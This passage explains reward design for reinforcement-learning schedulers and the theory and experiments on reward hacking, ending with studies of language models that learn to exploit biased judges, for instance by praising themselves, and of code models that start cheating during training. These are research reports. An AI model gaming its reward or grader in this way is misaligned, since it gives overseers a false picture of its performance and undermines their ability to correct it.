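Real schedulers don't know exact running times. When Goponenko and colleagues gave smallest-area-first the time limits that users had requested, it raised bounded slowdown on SDSC-SP2 by 9% instead of lowering it as it had with exact times, and it still raised area-weighted response time by 992%. On Blue Waters, it lowered bounded slowdown by 76% and raised area-weighted response time by 9%.

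A milder preference for short jobs did much less damage. One version of EASY backfilling chooses the job at the head of the queue by order of arrival and favours short jobs only when filling gaps. With exact running times, it lowered bounded slowdown by 15% and raised area-weighted response time by 10% on SDSC-SP2. On Blue Waters, it lowered slowdown by 47% and raised response time by 1%. Of the rules they tested, Goponenko and colleagues think only this one might be a practical way to lower slowdown while keeping some fairness.

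Putting the largest jobs first lowered area-weighted response time on SDSC-SP2 by 17% but raised bounded slowdown by 366%. A program rewarded for low slowdown would therefore learn to avoid this rule, even though it made the best use of the machine.

These results show that a learning scheduler whose reward is the negative of average bounded slowdown would score higher with smallest-area-first than with the baseline on all six logs. They don't establish what a trained policy would do. Training might stop at a gentler policy, like the gap-filling rule. But on SDSC-SP2 the gap-filling rule cuts slowdown by 15% and smallest-area-first cuts it by 77%, so further training would push the policy towards smallest-area-first if the scheduler could estimate running times well enough.

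Switching to area-weighted response time would still leave fairness unmeasured, because the metric doesn't depend on which jobs wait. Goponenko and colleagues therefore propose a companion fairness metric that gives each piece of computation more weight the longer it has waited. With exact running times, smallest-area-first made this metric 108% worse on Blue Waters and 626% worse on CEA-Curie, the two logs where area-weighted response time rose least.

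### Evidence from a learned scheduler

In *Qualitatively Analyzing Optimization Objectives in the Design of HPC Resource Manager*, Boëzennec, Dufossé and Pallez (2024) reproduced an influential supercomputer scheduler trained with reinforcement learning and examined its behaviour beyond the headline metric. They conclude that a percentage improvement can hide so much that the results are "opposed to the actual goals of the authors". Testing a learned policy gives more direct evidence than comparing fixed rules, although a single reproduction can't show how common the problem is.

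Boëzennec and colleagues consider both mean bounded slowdown and mean response time risky for purely numerical comparisons. Like Goponenko and colleagues, they argue for wider use of area-weighted response time, but the two groups disagree about utilisation. Boëzennec and colleagues find it a good objective despite some limitations, and suggest adding the standard deviation of throughput in problem cases. Goponenko and colleagues reject it for machines where jobs keep arriving. The HPC2N figures support Goponenko and colleagues' view, at least for judging how a scheduler treats different users.

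Averages over jobs remain popular as rewards. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* reports average bounded slowdown up to 59% better than EASY backfilling when EASY uses the running times users request, and 30% better when it uses the actual ones. The паper's reward is based on the same metric. The 2026 scheduler by Kurkure and colleagues rewards average waiting time.

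A reward based on waiting time also favors short jobs, but less strongly than one based on slowdown. In the five-job example, moving the long job ahead of a short one lengthens the short job's wait by ten hours and shortens the long job's by one hour, a ratio of 10 to 1. When the same change is measured in slowdown, the ratio is 100 to 1.

### A reward for waiting, size and utilisation

Fan and colleagues argue that no single reward function suits every site. For the supercomputer Theta, which exists to run large jobs, they gave their scheduler, DRAS, the three-part reward for waiting, size and utilisation described earlier. For a second supercomputer, Cori, where most jobs need only one or a few nodes, they used a reward aimed at short waits.

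DRAS also restricts what the program can do. At each decision, one neural network chooses a job from a window at the front of the queue, so older jobs get priority. If enough nodes are free, the job starts. If not, DRAS reserves nodes for it at the earliest possible time, and a second network chooses smaller jobs to fill the gap before the reservation begins. Once a large job has a reservation, the program can't keep postponing it to run smaller jobs.

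In tests on 21 months of Theta's job log, the longest wait under DRAS was 16 days with one learning algorithm and 20 days with another. First come, first served with backfilling had a longest wait of 13 days, but its average wait was much higher than that of DRAS. A learning scheduler without reservations left some jobs waiting 170 days, and large jobs waited noticeably longer than small ones, whereas their waits were similar under DRAS.

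Fan and colleagues attribute the lack of starvation mainly to reservations and backfilling, although the reward explicitly favours large jobs and jobs that have waited long. When they gave the same objectives to a conventional optimisation program that made no reservations, its longest wait was twice that of DRAS. Under the version with the 16-day maximum, only about 8% of jobs ran through a reservation, but those jobs used 55% of the computing time.

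*DRAS*, the later journal version by Fan, Li and colleagues, applies the same two-level design to four learning algorithms. Neither comparison combines the reservations with a slowdown reward, which would be the most useful test of how much the three-part reward contributes. A scheduler trained this way would still be rewarded for favouring short jobs when deciding what to reserve and backfill, but each reservation would limit how long the chosen large job could wait.

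## Step-by-step rewards that stand in for the final result

*RLScheduler* receives a single reward after 256 decisions, so a bad average slowdown doesn't show whether the mistake came at the third decision or the two-hundredth. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling*, Tassel, Gebser and Schekotihin (2021) test their scheduler on factory problems with 30 jobs that each visit 20 machines. Each schedule takes at least 600 decisions but has only one makespan.

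A reward that arrives only at the end of an episode is *sparse*. Many designers replace it with a *dense* reward, which arrives after every action or time step and is usually easier to learn from. But the program maximises the sum of these rewards, and that sum doesn't always rank schedules in the same order as the final result.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

DeepRM, the scheduler behind the earlier three-job example, uses a policy-gradient method that shows the difficulty. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, explains that for each action, training adds up the rewards from that action to the end of the episode. Training then subtracts the average of that sum over other attempts at the same jobs and makes the action more likely if the difference is positive.

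With an undiscounted reward at the end, every action in an episode gets credit for the same total reward. Training therefore makes a good decision in a bad schedule less likely, and the program needs many episodes before such errors average out. With a dense reward, an action's total includes only the rewards from that step onward, so a mistake at the third decision no longer counts against the two-hundredth.

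Q-learning, another common method, has a different version of the same problem. It keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. Burdett and Corry (2026), in *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing*, use the standard rule for updating it:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

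Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. A reward given right after an action changes that action's estimate the first time the program tries it. With a penalty at the end of a five-decision schedule, the first episode changes only the estimate for the fifth decision. The penalty can affect the estimate for the fourth decision in the second episode at the earliest, and the estimate for the first decision no sooner than the fifth episode.

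Until the program learns how its actions affect the final result, it chooses them by their immediate rewards, so it tends to learn first whatever earns reward early and often. If it gets a reward for each job started and a penalty at the end for missed deadlines, it will learn to start jobs quickly long before it learns which deadlines this causes it to miss. By then, it may rarely try anything else.

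More training can correct a slow start, but not the effect of a discount, which makes later penalties count for less. The reward in the five-job example has a dense version that adds up to exactly the original reward when there is no discount. Each hour, it subtracts one fifth of the sum of 1/(running time) over the unfinished jobs, plus w if the long job is late. Without a discount, the best policy finishes the long job on time whenever w is above 1.98. With γ at 0.9 per hour, w must be above 3.34, because the lateness penalties come after most of the waiting penalties and are discounted more. At w = 3, the best policy with this discount delivers the long job two hours late.

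### Dense rewards that add up to the final result

With γ at 1, DeepRM's per-step reward from the three-job example adds up to minus the sum of the jobs' slowdowns. Since the number of jobs is fixed, the policy with the highest return has the lowest average slowdown. Mao and colleagues give similar rewards for other metrics. Subtracting the number of unfinished jobs at each step targets average response time, and subtracting one point for each step on which any job is unfinished targets makespan.

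They trained one policy for slowdown and another for response time, on a simulated cluster receiving 130% of the work it could handle. The table compares both policies with shortest job first.

| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained for slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 steps |
| DeepRM trained for response time | 4.16 | 15.08 steps |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 steps |

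An exact dense reward solves part of the credit-assignment problem but keeps whatever bias the metric has. Each policy did best on the metric it was trained for, but the one trained for slowdown had a longer average response time than shortest-job-first scheduling. At 110% load, the slowdown policy held a job back in 23.4% of time steps even though there was room to run it. Almost all the jobs it held back were long ones, which took 10 to 15 steps, while four fifths of all jobs took 1 to 3. The policy had learned to keep space free for short jobs that hadn't arrived yet.

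Decima, a later scheduler for data-processing clusters, makes decisions at irregular times, so its reward has to account for elapsed time. In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) set the reward to minus the time since the last action multiplied by the number of jobs in the system. If three jobs are present for two seconds, the reward is −6. Over an episode, the penalties add up to the total time that jobs spend in the system, which is their total response time if they all finish.

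When jobs keep arriving, some are always unfinished, so the argument has to use averages. By Little's law, the average number of jobs in a stable system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each job spends there. The scheduler can't change the arrival rate, so keeping fewer jobs in the system on average shortens the average response time.

Training episodes still have to end, and when they ended at a fixed time, Decima learned to put off large jobs until the episode was over. To see why, suppose a ten-hour job is waiting at hour 0, and a one-hour job arrives then and every two hours after that. If the scheduler runs the first short job and then the long one, the long job finishes at hour 11, and the next nine short jobs wait a total of 45 hours. If it never starts the long job, no short job waits, but the scheduler loses one point for every hour the long job remains unfinished.

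In an episode that always ends at hour 40, running the long job saves 29 points but loses 45, so the best policy never runs it. On a real machine, which doesn't stop at hour 40, the penalty for leaving the job waiting keeps growing, so the scheduler should run it. Decima's developers saw this failure when some jobs waited indefinitely after the scheduler was run on a continuous stream of jobs.

To fix this, they ended each training episode at a random time that the program can't predict, drawn from an exponential distribution so that the expected time remaining is always the same. This removes the incentive to wait for the end, but some bias towards the near future remains. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a fixed chance of stopping at each step is equivalent, on average, to a discount. In the example, a mean episode length of 40 hours would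 still slightly favour neglecting the long job, but a mean of 100 hours would favour running it. Decima's episodes grew during training until they averaged a few hundred job arrivals.

Random job arrivals also affect dense rewards. A burst of large jobs just after a good decision makes that decision look bad. Decima's training therefore repeats the same sequence of arrivals several times and compares each run only with the others on that sequence.

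Makespan has exact dense versions too. Burdett and Corry describe a reward equal to the makespan of the partial schedule before an action minus its makespan afterwards. If C₀ is the makespan of the empty schedule and Cₙ the makespan after the last action, the rewards add up to

(C₀ − C₁) + (C₁ − C₂) + … + (Cₙ₋₁ − Cₙ) = C₀ − Cₙ

The intermediate terms cancel and C₀ is zero, so the rewards add up to minus the final makespan. Burdett and Corry call this reward myopic because it reflects only the immediate change. That criticism is fair if the program discounts later rewards. Without a discount, this reward gives the same return as the end-only reward, so the best policy is also the same.

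A reward based on a *lower bound* on the makespan can penalize a bad decision sooner. The bound is a time that no completion of the current partial schedule can beat. Suppose two identical machines must run three one-hour jobs and one three-hour job. The bound starts at 3 hours, the length of the long job. If the scheduler starts short jobs on both machines, the long job can't start until hour 1 and the bound rises to 4. A reward equal to the fall in the bound subtracts one point at the decision that caused the delay, when the makespan of the partial schedule is still only 1 hour.

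Rewards based on changes in the lower bound also telescope. Once all the jobs are scheduled, the bound equals the makespan, so the total reward is the initial bound minus the makespan. Because the initial bound is the same for every schedule, it doesn't affect which one is best.

### Dense rewards that only resemble the final result

In *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2021) also want a short makespan but avoid rewarding it directly because of the credit assignment problem. Their reward at each time step is minus the number of waiting jobs. They describe minimising the sum of waiting jobs over all time steps as "strongly associated" with minimising makespan.

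This reward exactly measures a different metric. The number of waiting jobs, added up over time, is the total waiting time, which differs from total response time only by the processing time, which the scheduler can't change. The waiting-job reward therefore equals the Decima reward plus a constant, so the policy that maximises it has the lowest average response time and the preference for short jobs that comes with minimising that metric.

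The four jobs on two machines show that the two goals can conflict. If the short jobs go first, two start immediately, and the third short job and the long job each wait one hour, so total waiting is 2 hours and the makespan is 4 hours. If the long job starts immediately, the three short jobs run one after another on the other machine and wait 0, 1 and 2 hours, so total waiting is 3 hours and the makespan is 3 hours. A program with the waiting-job reward would learn the schedule with the longer makespan.

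This example has parallel machines, whereas Park and colleagues and Tassel and colleagues study job shops, where each job must visit particular machines in a set order. The conflict can occur there too. Suppose job X needs one hour on machine 1 and then four on machine 2, and job Y needs two hours on machine 1 and then one on machine 2. Running X first gives 3 hours of waiting and a makespan of 6, while running Y first gives 2 hours of waiting and a makespan of 7. Neither example shows how often the two goals conflict on realistic problems. On many of them, a schedule with little waiting will also finish early.

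Tassel and colleagues reward their scheduler for *scheduled area*. The reward for each action is the processing time of the operation it starts, minus any time that machines stand idle before the next decision. They say that maximising scheduled area is different from minimising makespan but closely related.

In fact the two are equivalent if the reward counts idle time on every machine until the last job finishes, as their formula implies. Let P be the total processing time, m the number of machines and C the makespan. The machines are busy for P hours and idle for mC − P, so the undiscounted return is

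P − (mC − P) = 2P − mC

P and m are fixed, so a higher return always means a shorter makespan. This isn't guaranteed if the reward counts only the gaps between jobs and leaves out the idle time after a machine's last job. Neither schedule for the four jobs has any gaps, so both would get the same return.

The table gives the undiscounted return of each reward for the four jobs. The last row shows another reward that Burdett and Corry describe, which subtracts the makespan of the partial schedule after every decision. Its return depends on the order in which the program books the jobs, and the table uses the best order for each schedule.

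| Reward | Short jobs first (makespan 4) | Long job at once (makespan 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the makespan, at the end | −4 | −3 |
| Fall in the partial makespan | −4 | −3 |
| Fall in the lower bound | −1 | 0 |
| Scheduled area, all idle time | 4 | 6 |
| Scheduled area, gaps only | 6 | 6 |
| Minus the number of waiting jobs | −2 | −3 |
| Minus the partial makespan | −8 | −10 |

The rewards in the first four rows rank the schedules correctly, the fifth gives a tie, and the last two favour the schedule with the longer makespan. The second and last rows use the same quantity, but the second rewards the change in it while the last rewards its level, and this difference alone reverses the ranking.

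Even an exact reward can penalize the wrong action. In Tassel and colleagues' system, when the scheduler starts several jobs at the same moment, only the last of those actions gets the penalty for idle machines. The researchers consider this a minor problem because the delay is short and their training method accounts for rewards several steps ahead.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping keeps the original reward and adds intermediate rewards to guide the program towards it. These additions can easily create a new goal. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and rewarded it for getting closer. Riding away carried no penalty, so the program learned to circle near the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the target. A scheduler that can pause jobs could similarly exploit a bonus for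 starting late jobs by repeatedly pausing and restarting one.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the program moves from s to s′, it receives the original reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of three steps, the additions come to

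(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, just as the partial makespans did. Φ₀ depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. If the final state has a potential of zero, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ₀, and the best policy stays the best. The same calculation works from any later state, so the added rewards never change which action is best. For the bicycle, a potential based on distance would subtract as much reward for riding away as it added for riding back, so a full circle would earn nothing without a discount.

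The proof holds only if the added rewards use the same discount factor γ as the training. Burdett and Corry give a version without γ, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only when γ is 1. At a lower γ, the intermediate potentials don't cancel completely, and the policy collects more reward by reaching high-potential states early. If the potential is the share of operations completed, this rewards doing short operations first.

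The final potential also has to be zero, or its discounted value must at least not depend on the policy. Otherwise, the γ³Φ₃ term left in the total lets the program gain reward by ending the episode in a particular state or at a particular time.

Rewarding the potential itself, instead of the change in it, can alter the best policy even without a discount. Burdett and Corry also list a reward that adds a multiple, λ, of the share of operations completed. Suppose the four-job scheduler receives minus the makespan at the end, plus λ times the share of jobs finished at the end of each hour. The shares add up to 3 if the short jobs go first and to 1.75 if the long job starts at once. Putting the short jobs first takes an hour longer, but the larger bonus outweighs that hour whenever λ is above 0.8. Rewarding each hour's increase in the share would give both schedules a total bonus of λ, so the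 shorter schedule would still score higher.

Because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, it also preserves any error in the original reward. In the five-job example with w at 1, the best policy makes the long job two hours late. To get the program to start that job sooner, an engineer might add a potential of 5 while the job is running. The program gains 5 points when the job starts and loses them when it finishes, so the returns are still −4.28 for the late schedule and −6.24 for the punctual one. Early in training, the program might well start the long job sooner and appear to have improved, but further training would make the job late again unless the engineer raised w.

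The benefit of shaping also has a theoretical limit. Dai analyses it using maximum expected hitting cost, which reflects how much reward a program can lose while getting from one state to another. Potential-based shaping can change this measure by at most a factor of two. The measure is a worst case over pairs of states, so the reduction in training time on a particular scheduling problem could be quite different.

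### When an approximate reward trains a better policy

In *SOAR*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an approximate dense reward worked better than an exact one. Their system schedules warehouse robots that carry shelves to human pickers. The goal is to minimise makespan, which they define as the time when the last robot finishes. A makespan reward arrives late and gives most of the robots no feedback. If one robot finishes at hour 10 and another at hour 7, getting the second one done by hour 6 doesn't change the makespan.

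Their solution is a potential that depends on every robot but mostly on the busiest. If robot r has been active for time Tᵣ and there are N robots, it is

Φ = ((T₁ᵖ + T₂ᵖ + … + T_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the largest of the times. Tang and colleagues use p = 8. In the four-job example, with machines in place of robots, the active times are 2 and 4 hours if the short jobs go first, and 3 hours each if the long job starts immediately. The average is 3 either way, but at p = 8 the potential is about 3.67 for the first schedule and 3 for the second, so it favours the shorter makespan.

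A lower potential doesn't always mean a shorter makespan. Two robots that both finish at hour 10 have a potential of 10, while two that finish at hours 10.8 and 5 have a potential of about 9.9. The second outcome would earn more reward despite its longer makespan. With 15 robots and p = 8, the schedule with the lowest potential could in principle have a makespan up to 40% longer than necessary.

The reward is the negative of the discounted change in potential, following the 1999 formula, but the formula's guarantee doesn't apply. The shaping term is the whole reward, so there is no original reward whose optimal policy it could preserve. The guarantee also requires the final potential to be zero, which it isn't here. If it were, every policy would earn the same return and the program would have nothing to learn. The discounting differs too, since the formula applies γ once per decision and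 the training applies it per unit of time.

Tang and colleagues compared this reward with two others, one using the sum of the robots' times as the potential and one using the maximum. Without a discount, the rewards in the maximum version sum to exactly the negative of the makespan. The table gives the makespan of the trained policies.

| Dataset | p = 8 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, small | 811 | 895 | 877 |
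| Synthetic, medium | 1,388 | 1,441 | 1,447 |
| Synthetic, large | 2,160 | 2,348 | 2,272 |
| Real warehouse, small | 407 | 420 | 428 |
| Real warehouse, medium | 653 | 684 | 666 |
| Real warehouse, large | 828 | 877 | 850 |

The maximum version produced makespans 2% to 8% longer than the p = 8 version on all six datasets, even though it matches the goal more closely. The likely reason is that it gives a signal only when an action raises the largest time, while the p = 8 reward depends on every robot's time. Raising p to 32 made training unstable, and very low values gave too little weight to the busiest robot. The benefit of p = 8 to training evidently outweighed the error in the reward here, but a stronger learning algorithm might reverse that because it would get closer to the policy that maximises each reward.

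None of the three versions gives its reward only at the end, so the comparison doesn't show how much dense rewards improve on sparse ones. Tassel and colleagues' policies had an average makespan of 2,203 on ten benchmark problems, compared with 2,449 for the better of two hand-written rules. But the researchers did not train the same system on an end-only reward, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the dense reward.

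Burdett and Corry tried several rewards in Q-learning on 18 factory problems, including the change in makespan, the partial makespan and the share of completed operations. They report that the choice of reward had "minimal impact" and give results for only one reward. The exploration method mattered more. A method that balanced an action's estimated value against how often the program had tried it found a better schedule than the usual random exploration on 17 of the 18 problems.

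This result may not carry over to other schedulers. The program ran 20,000 episodes on each problem and kept the best schedule from any of them, which was sometimes better than the one its final estimates would have chosen. This makes it partly a random search, and a poor reward does less harm because the program chooses which schedule to keep by makespan. A scheduler for a live queue can't try 20,000 schedules first, so it depends much more on what it has learned from the reward.

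## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder

When the reward is wrong, better learning can make the behaviour worse. In the five-job example with a weight of 1 on lateness, a barely trained scheduler might deliver the long job on time by chance, but a well-trained one won't.

The best-known case is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing into other boats and catching fire. Its score, the only measure used in training, was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

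### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an improvement in a proxy could make the true objective worse. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

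J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no switch from a policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under the first and lowers the return under the second.

In the five-job example, suppose the first reward is the negative of mean slowdown and the second is the negative of hours late. Running all four short jobs before the long one, instead of only two, lowers mean slowdown from 6.24 to 2.28 but makes the long job two hours late, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the long job were due at hour 14, the pair would be unhackable, but only because every order would earn zero for lateness and the second reward would no longer distinguish between schedules.

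Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random) only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same return, or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.

The proof depends on the fact that a return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If F(s, a) is that expected count, with later visits discounted, then

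J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

A reward function acts as a direction in the space of visit counts, and the return measures how far a policy lies along that direction. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, so from a point inside the region, a small change to the policy can move it in any direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

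Even a small error in a weight is enough. Suppose the true objective puts a weight of 3 on each hour of lateness and the proxy puts 3.5. Both rank the five schedules in the same order, from best to worst: two short jobs first, then three, one, four and none. Now allow a random policy that runs two short jobs, then starts the long job 20% of the time and finishes the short jobs first the other 80%. The table compares this policy with one that always runs one short job before the long one.

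| Policy | True objective (w = 3) | Proxy (w = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice after two short jobs | −7.87 | −8.67 |
| Always one short job first | −8.22 | −8.22 |

The first policy is better under the true objective and worse under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But the pair is harmless if training goes well, because the same schedule is best under both weights. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. Under that definition, a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as a fault in the proxy, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such a policy.

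The result changes if the scheduler can choose from only a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random. If at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. Skalse and colleagues find this partner by gradually changing the reward towards one that reverses the order of some policies, and stopping when the first of these tie. In the five-job example, running all four short jobs first ties with running only one first when the weight falls from 3 to 2.97. No other comparison changes at that point, and below it those two schedules swap places.

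The theorem still holds when bad policies are ruled out, leaving all policies whose return is within a small margin of the best. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The reason is that both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

On a finite set of policies, a reward can safely leave something out. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In this example, an omission is safe as long as the rooms left out are worth no more in total than any single room the proxy counts.

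### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) add assumptions about how the world works and reach a harsher conclusion about omissions. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimises a reward that covers only some of these attributes. Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it a little, use the freed resources for a rewarded attribute, and score higher. So if the machine ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

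One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person values the sum of all four, but limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4, the total is 18.8. Shifting resources towards the rewarded pair helps at first, and the total peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the reward is still rising at that point, so the machine keeps shifting resources. When the omitted attributes reach zero, the rewarded ones are at about 7.1 each and the total has fallen to 14.1.

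In the general theorem, the loss has no limit when three conditions hold. First, the machine must maximise its reward. Second, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last. Third, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The last condition fails for the five jobs, because the long job can be at most two hours late if the machine never stands idle. It can hold for a live queue, where short jobs keep arriving and a long job's wait has no upper limit. The objectives may also not conflict at first. If a factory's current schedule leaves machines idle unnecessarily, removing that idle time can both shorten the makespan and meet more deadlines. This may be why *SLAB*'s makespan reward also produced low tardiness on large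 orders. In the model, a trade-off becomes unavoidable only once the slack is gone, so early gains on every measure don't guarantee that a reward will stay safe with further training.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

These theorems show what could go wrong, but not how often it happens when a program is trained. In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic experiments on this. They built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained programs of varying capability on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one.

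| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

The experiments varied capability mainly through the size of the neural network, with parameter counts ranging over two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward.

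In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, and the behaviour became qualitatively different at a certain network size. The policy described earlier, which stopped its cars on the highway ramp, appeared only in larger networks. Smaller ones let their cars merge and slowed the other traffic slightly, so an engineer who extrapolated from them would have had no warning of the change. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the one the researchers trusted in this setting had a single hidden layer of four units.

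Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. In one traffic test they rounded the program's acceleration commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing for infection gave the program better information and had a similar but smaller effect.

Longer training exposed a fault in Riverraid's proxy reward that larger networks had not. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. The paper's summary lists this proxy as harmless, based mainly on tests that varied network size. With more training steps, however, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept improving. The count of one harmful reward among the four with wrong weights therefore depends on how the researchers increased capability.

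Some of the harm also depends on whose objective counts as the true one. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see many infections. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost to a patient who couldn't easily afford insulin. A health official might prefer the larger network in the COVID simulation, and a wealthier patient might prefer it in the diabetes simulation.

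For each trained program, the researchers measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs. Only the highway reward based on average speed had a negative correlation. The other proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including some that led to worse behaviour. A designer who checks that a metric rises and falls with the true objective on existing schedules could therefore still choose a harmful reward.

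The experiments by Pan and colleagues show that the same reward can be safe for one program and harmful for a more capable one. Five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice, because they designed all nine rewards to be flawed.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the finding about correlation into a definition. They think requiring a proxy to be unhackable is too restrictive, since designers almost never have a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind and choose a reward that tracks their goal under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally.

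Their definition starts from a *base policy* that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and in a language model trained on human feedback, the proxies met the definition and the correlation broke down under optimisation. This supports the 2022 results, although three of the four settings come from the same set of simulations used for those results.

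Supercomputer metrics probably follow the same pattern. Under first-come, first-served scheduling, average slowdown and area-weighted response time should rise and fall together with congestion, so slowdown would look like a good proxy for area-weighted response time. But sorting the queue by smallest area greatly lowers slowdown, and on SDSC-SP2 it raised area-weighted response time almost elevenfold.

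The definition also helps explain why so many proxies work. A reward needs to be accurate only over the behaviour the trained program reaches, and many programs never behave very differently from what the designer imagined. Four of the nine rewards in the 2022 experiments did no harm as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more points in the ordinary game. OpenAI says in its account of the boat that imperfect proxies often work well, and Skalse and colleagues say that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. A scheduler that can only reorder a queue has fewer ways to exploit its reward than a program that can write and run code.

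If the danger comes from leaving familiar behaviour, one remedy is to penalise leaving it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be larger when the proxy correlates more weakly with the true reward.

Developers of language models already use a penalty called KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, because a few different choices early on can lead to a completely different queue. They also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a policy does something that the base policy rarely does. Suppose a new policy chooses one of two actions half the time.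 If the base policy chooses that action 1% of the time instead of 10%, the KL penalty is about three times as large and the chi-squared penalty about fourteen times. The heavier penalty makes sense because the correlation gives the least assurance about rare behaviour. Penalties based on visits led to higher true reward than penalties based on action probabilities in all their experimental environments.

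### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, whose developers use reinforcement learning to improve answers after the initial training on text. The reward is often a second model's grade of the answer, so any grading errors become errors in the reward.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models on scores from a judge with a known bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. After a certain training step, the biased score kept climbing while a score without the bias fell or levelled off. In two other settings, no hacking appeared. The researchers suspect that the behaviour the judge favoured was so rare there that the model needed many more steps to discover it. If so, the absence of hacking in a short training run may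 mean only that the model hasn't found the flaw yet. Models that exploited the bias got worse in the field they were trained on, but some barely declined on general tests such as Arena-Hard, so a broad test could miss the damage.

It is also hard to predict when hacking will begin. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study models that learn to write code and find that the starting point varies widely between training set-ups and even between repeated runs of the same one. How often a model cheats at the start of training doesn't determine when hacking begins. Their simulator, which learns from a few smaller training runs, predicted the median starting point for new set-ups with an error of 11.3%. They used it to choose the order and mix of training tasks, and found arrangements of the same tasks that let models train for 96.6% longer without hacking. Changes to training can therefore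 delay the harm from a flawed reward even if nobody corrects it.

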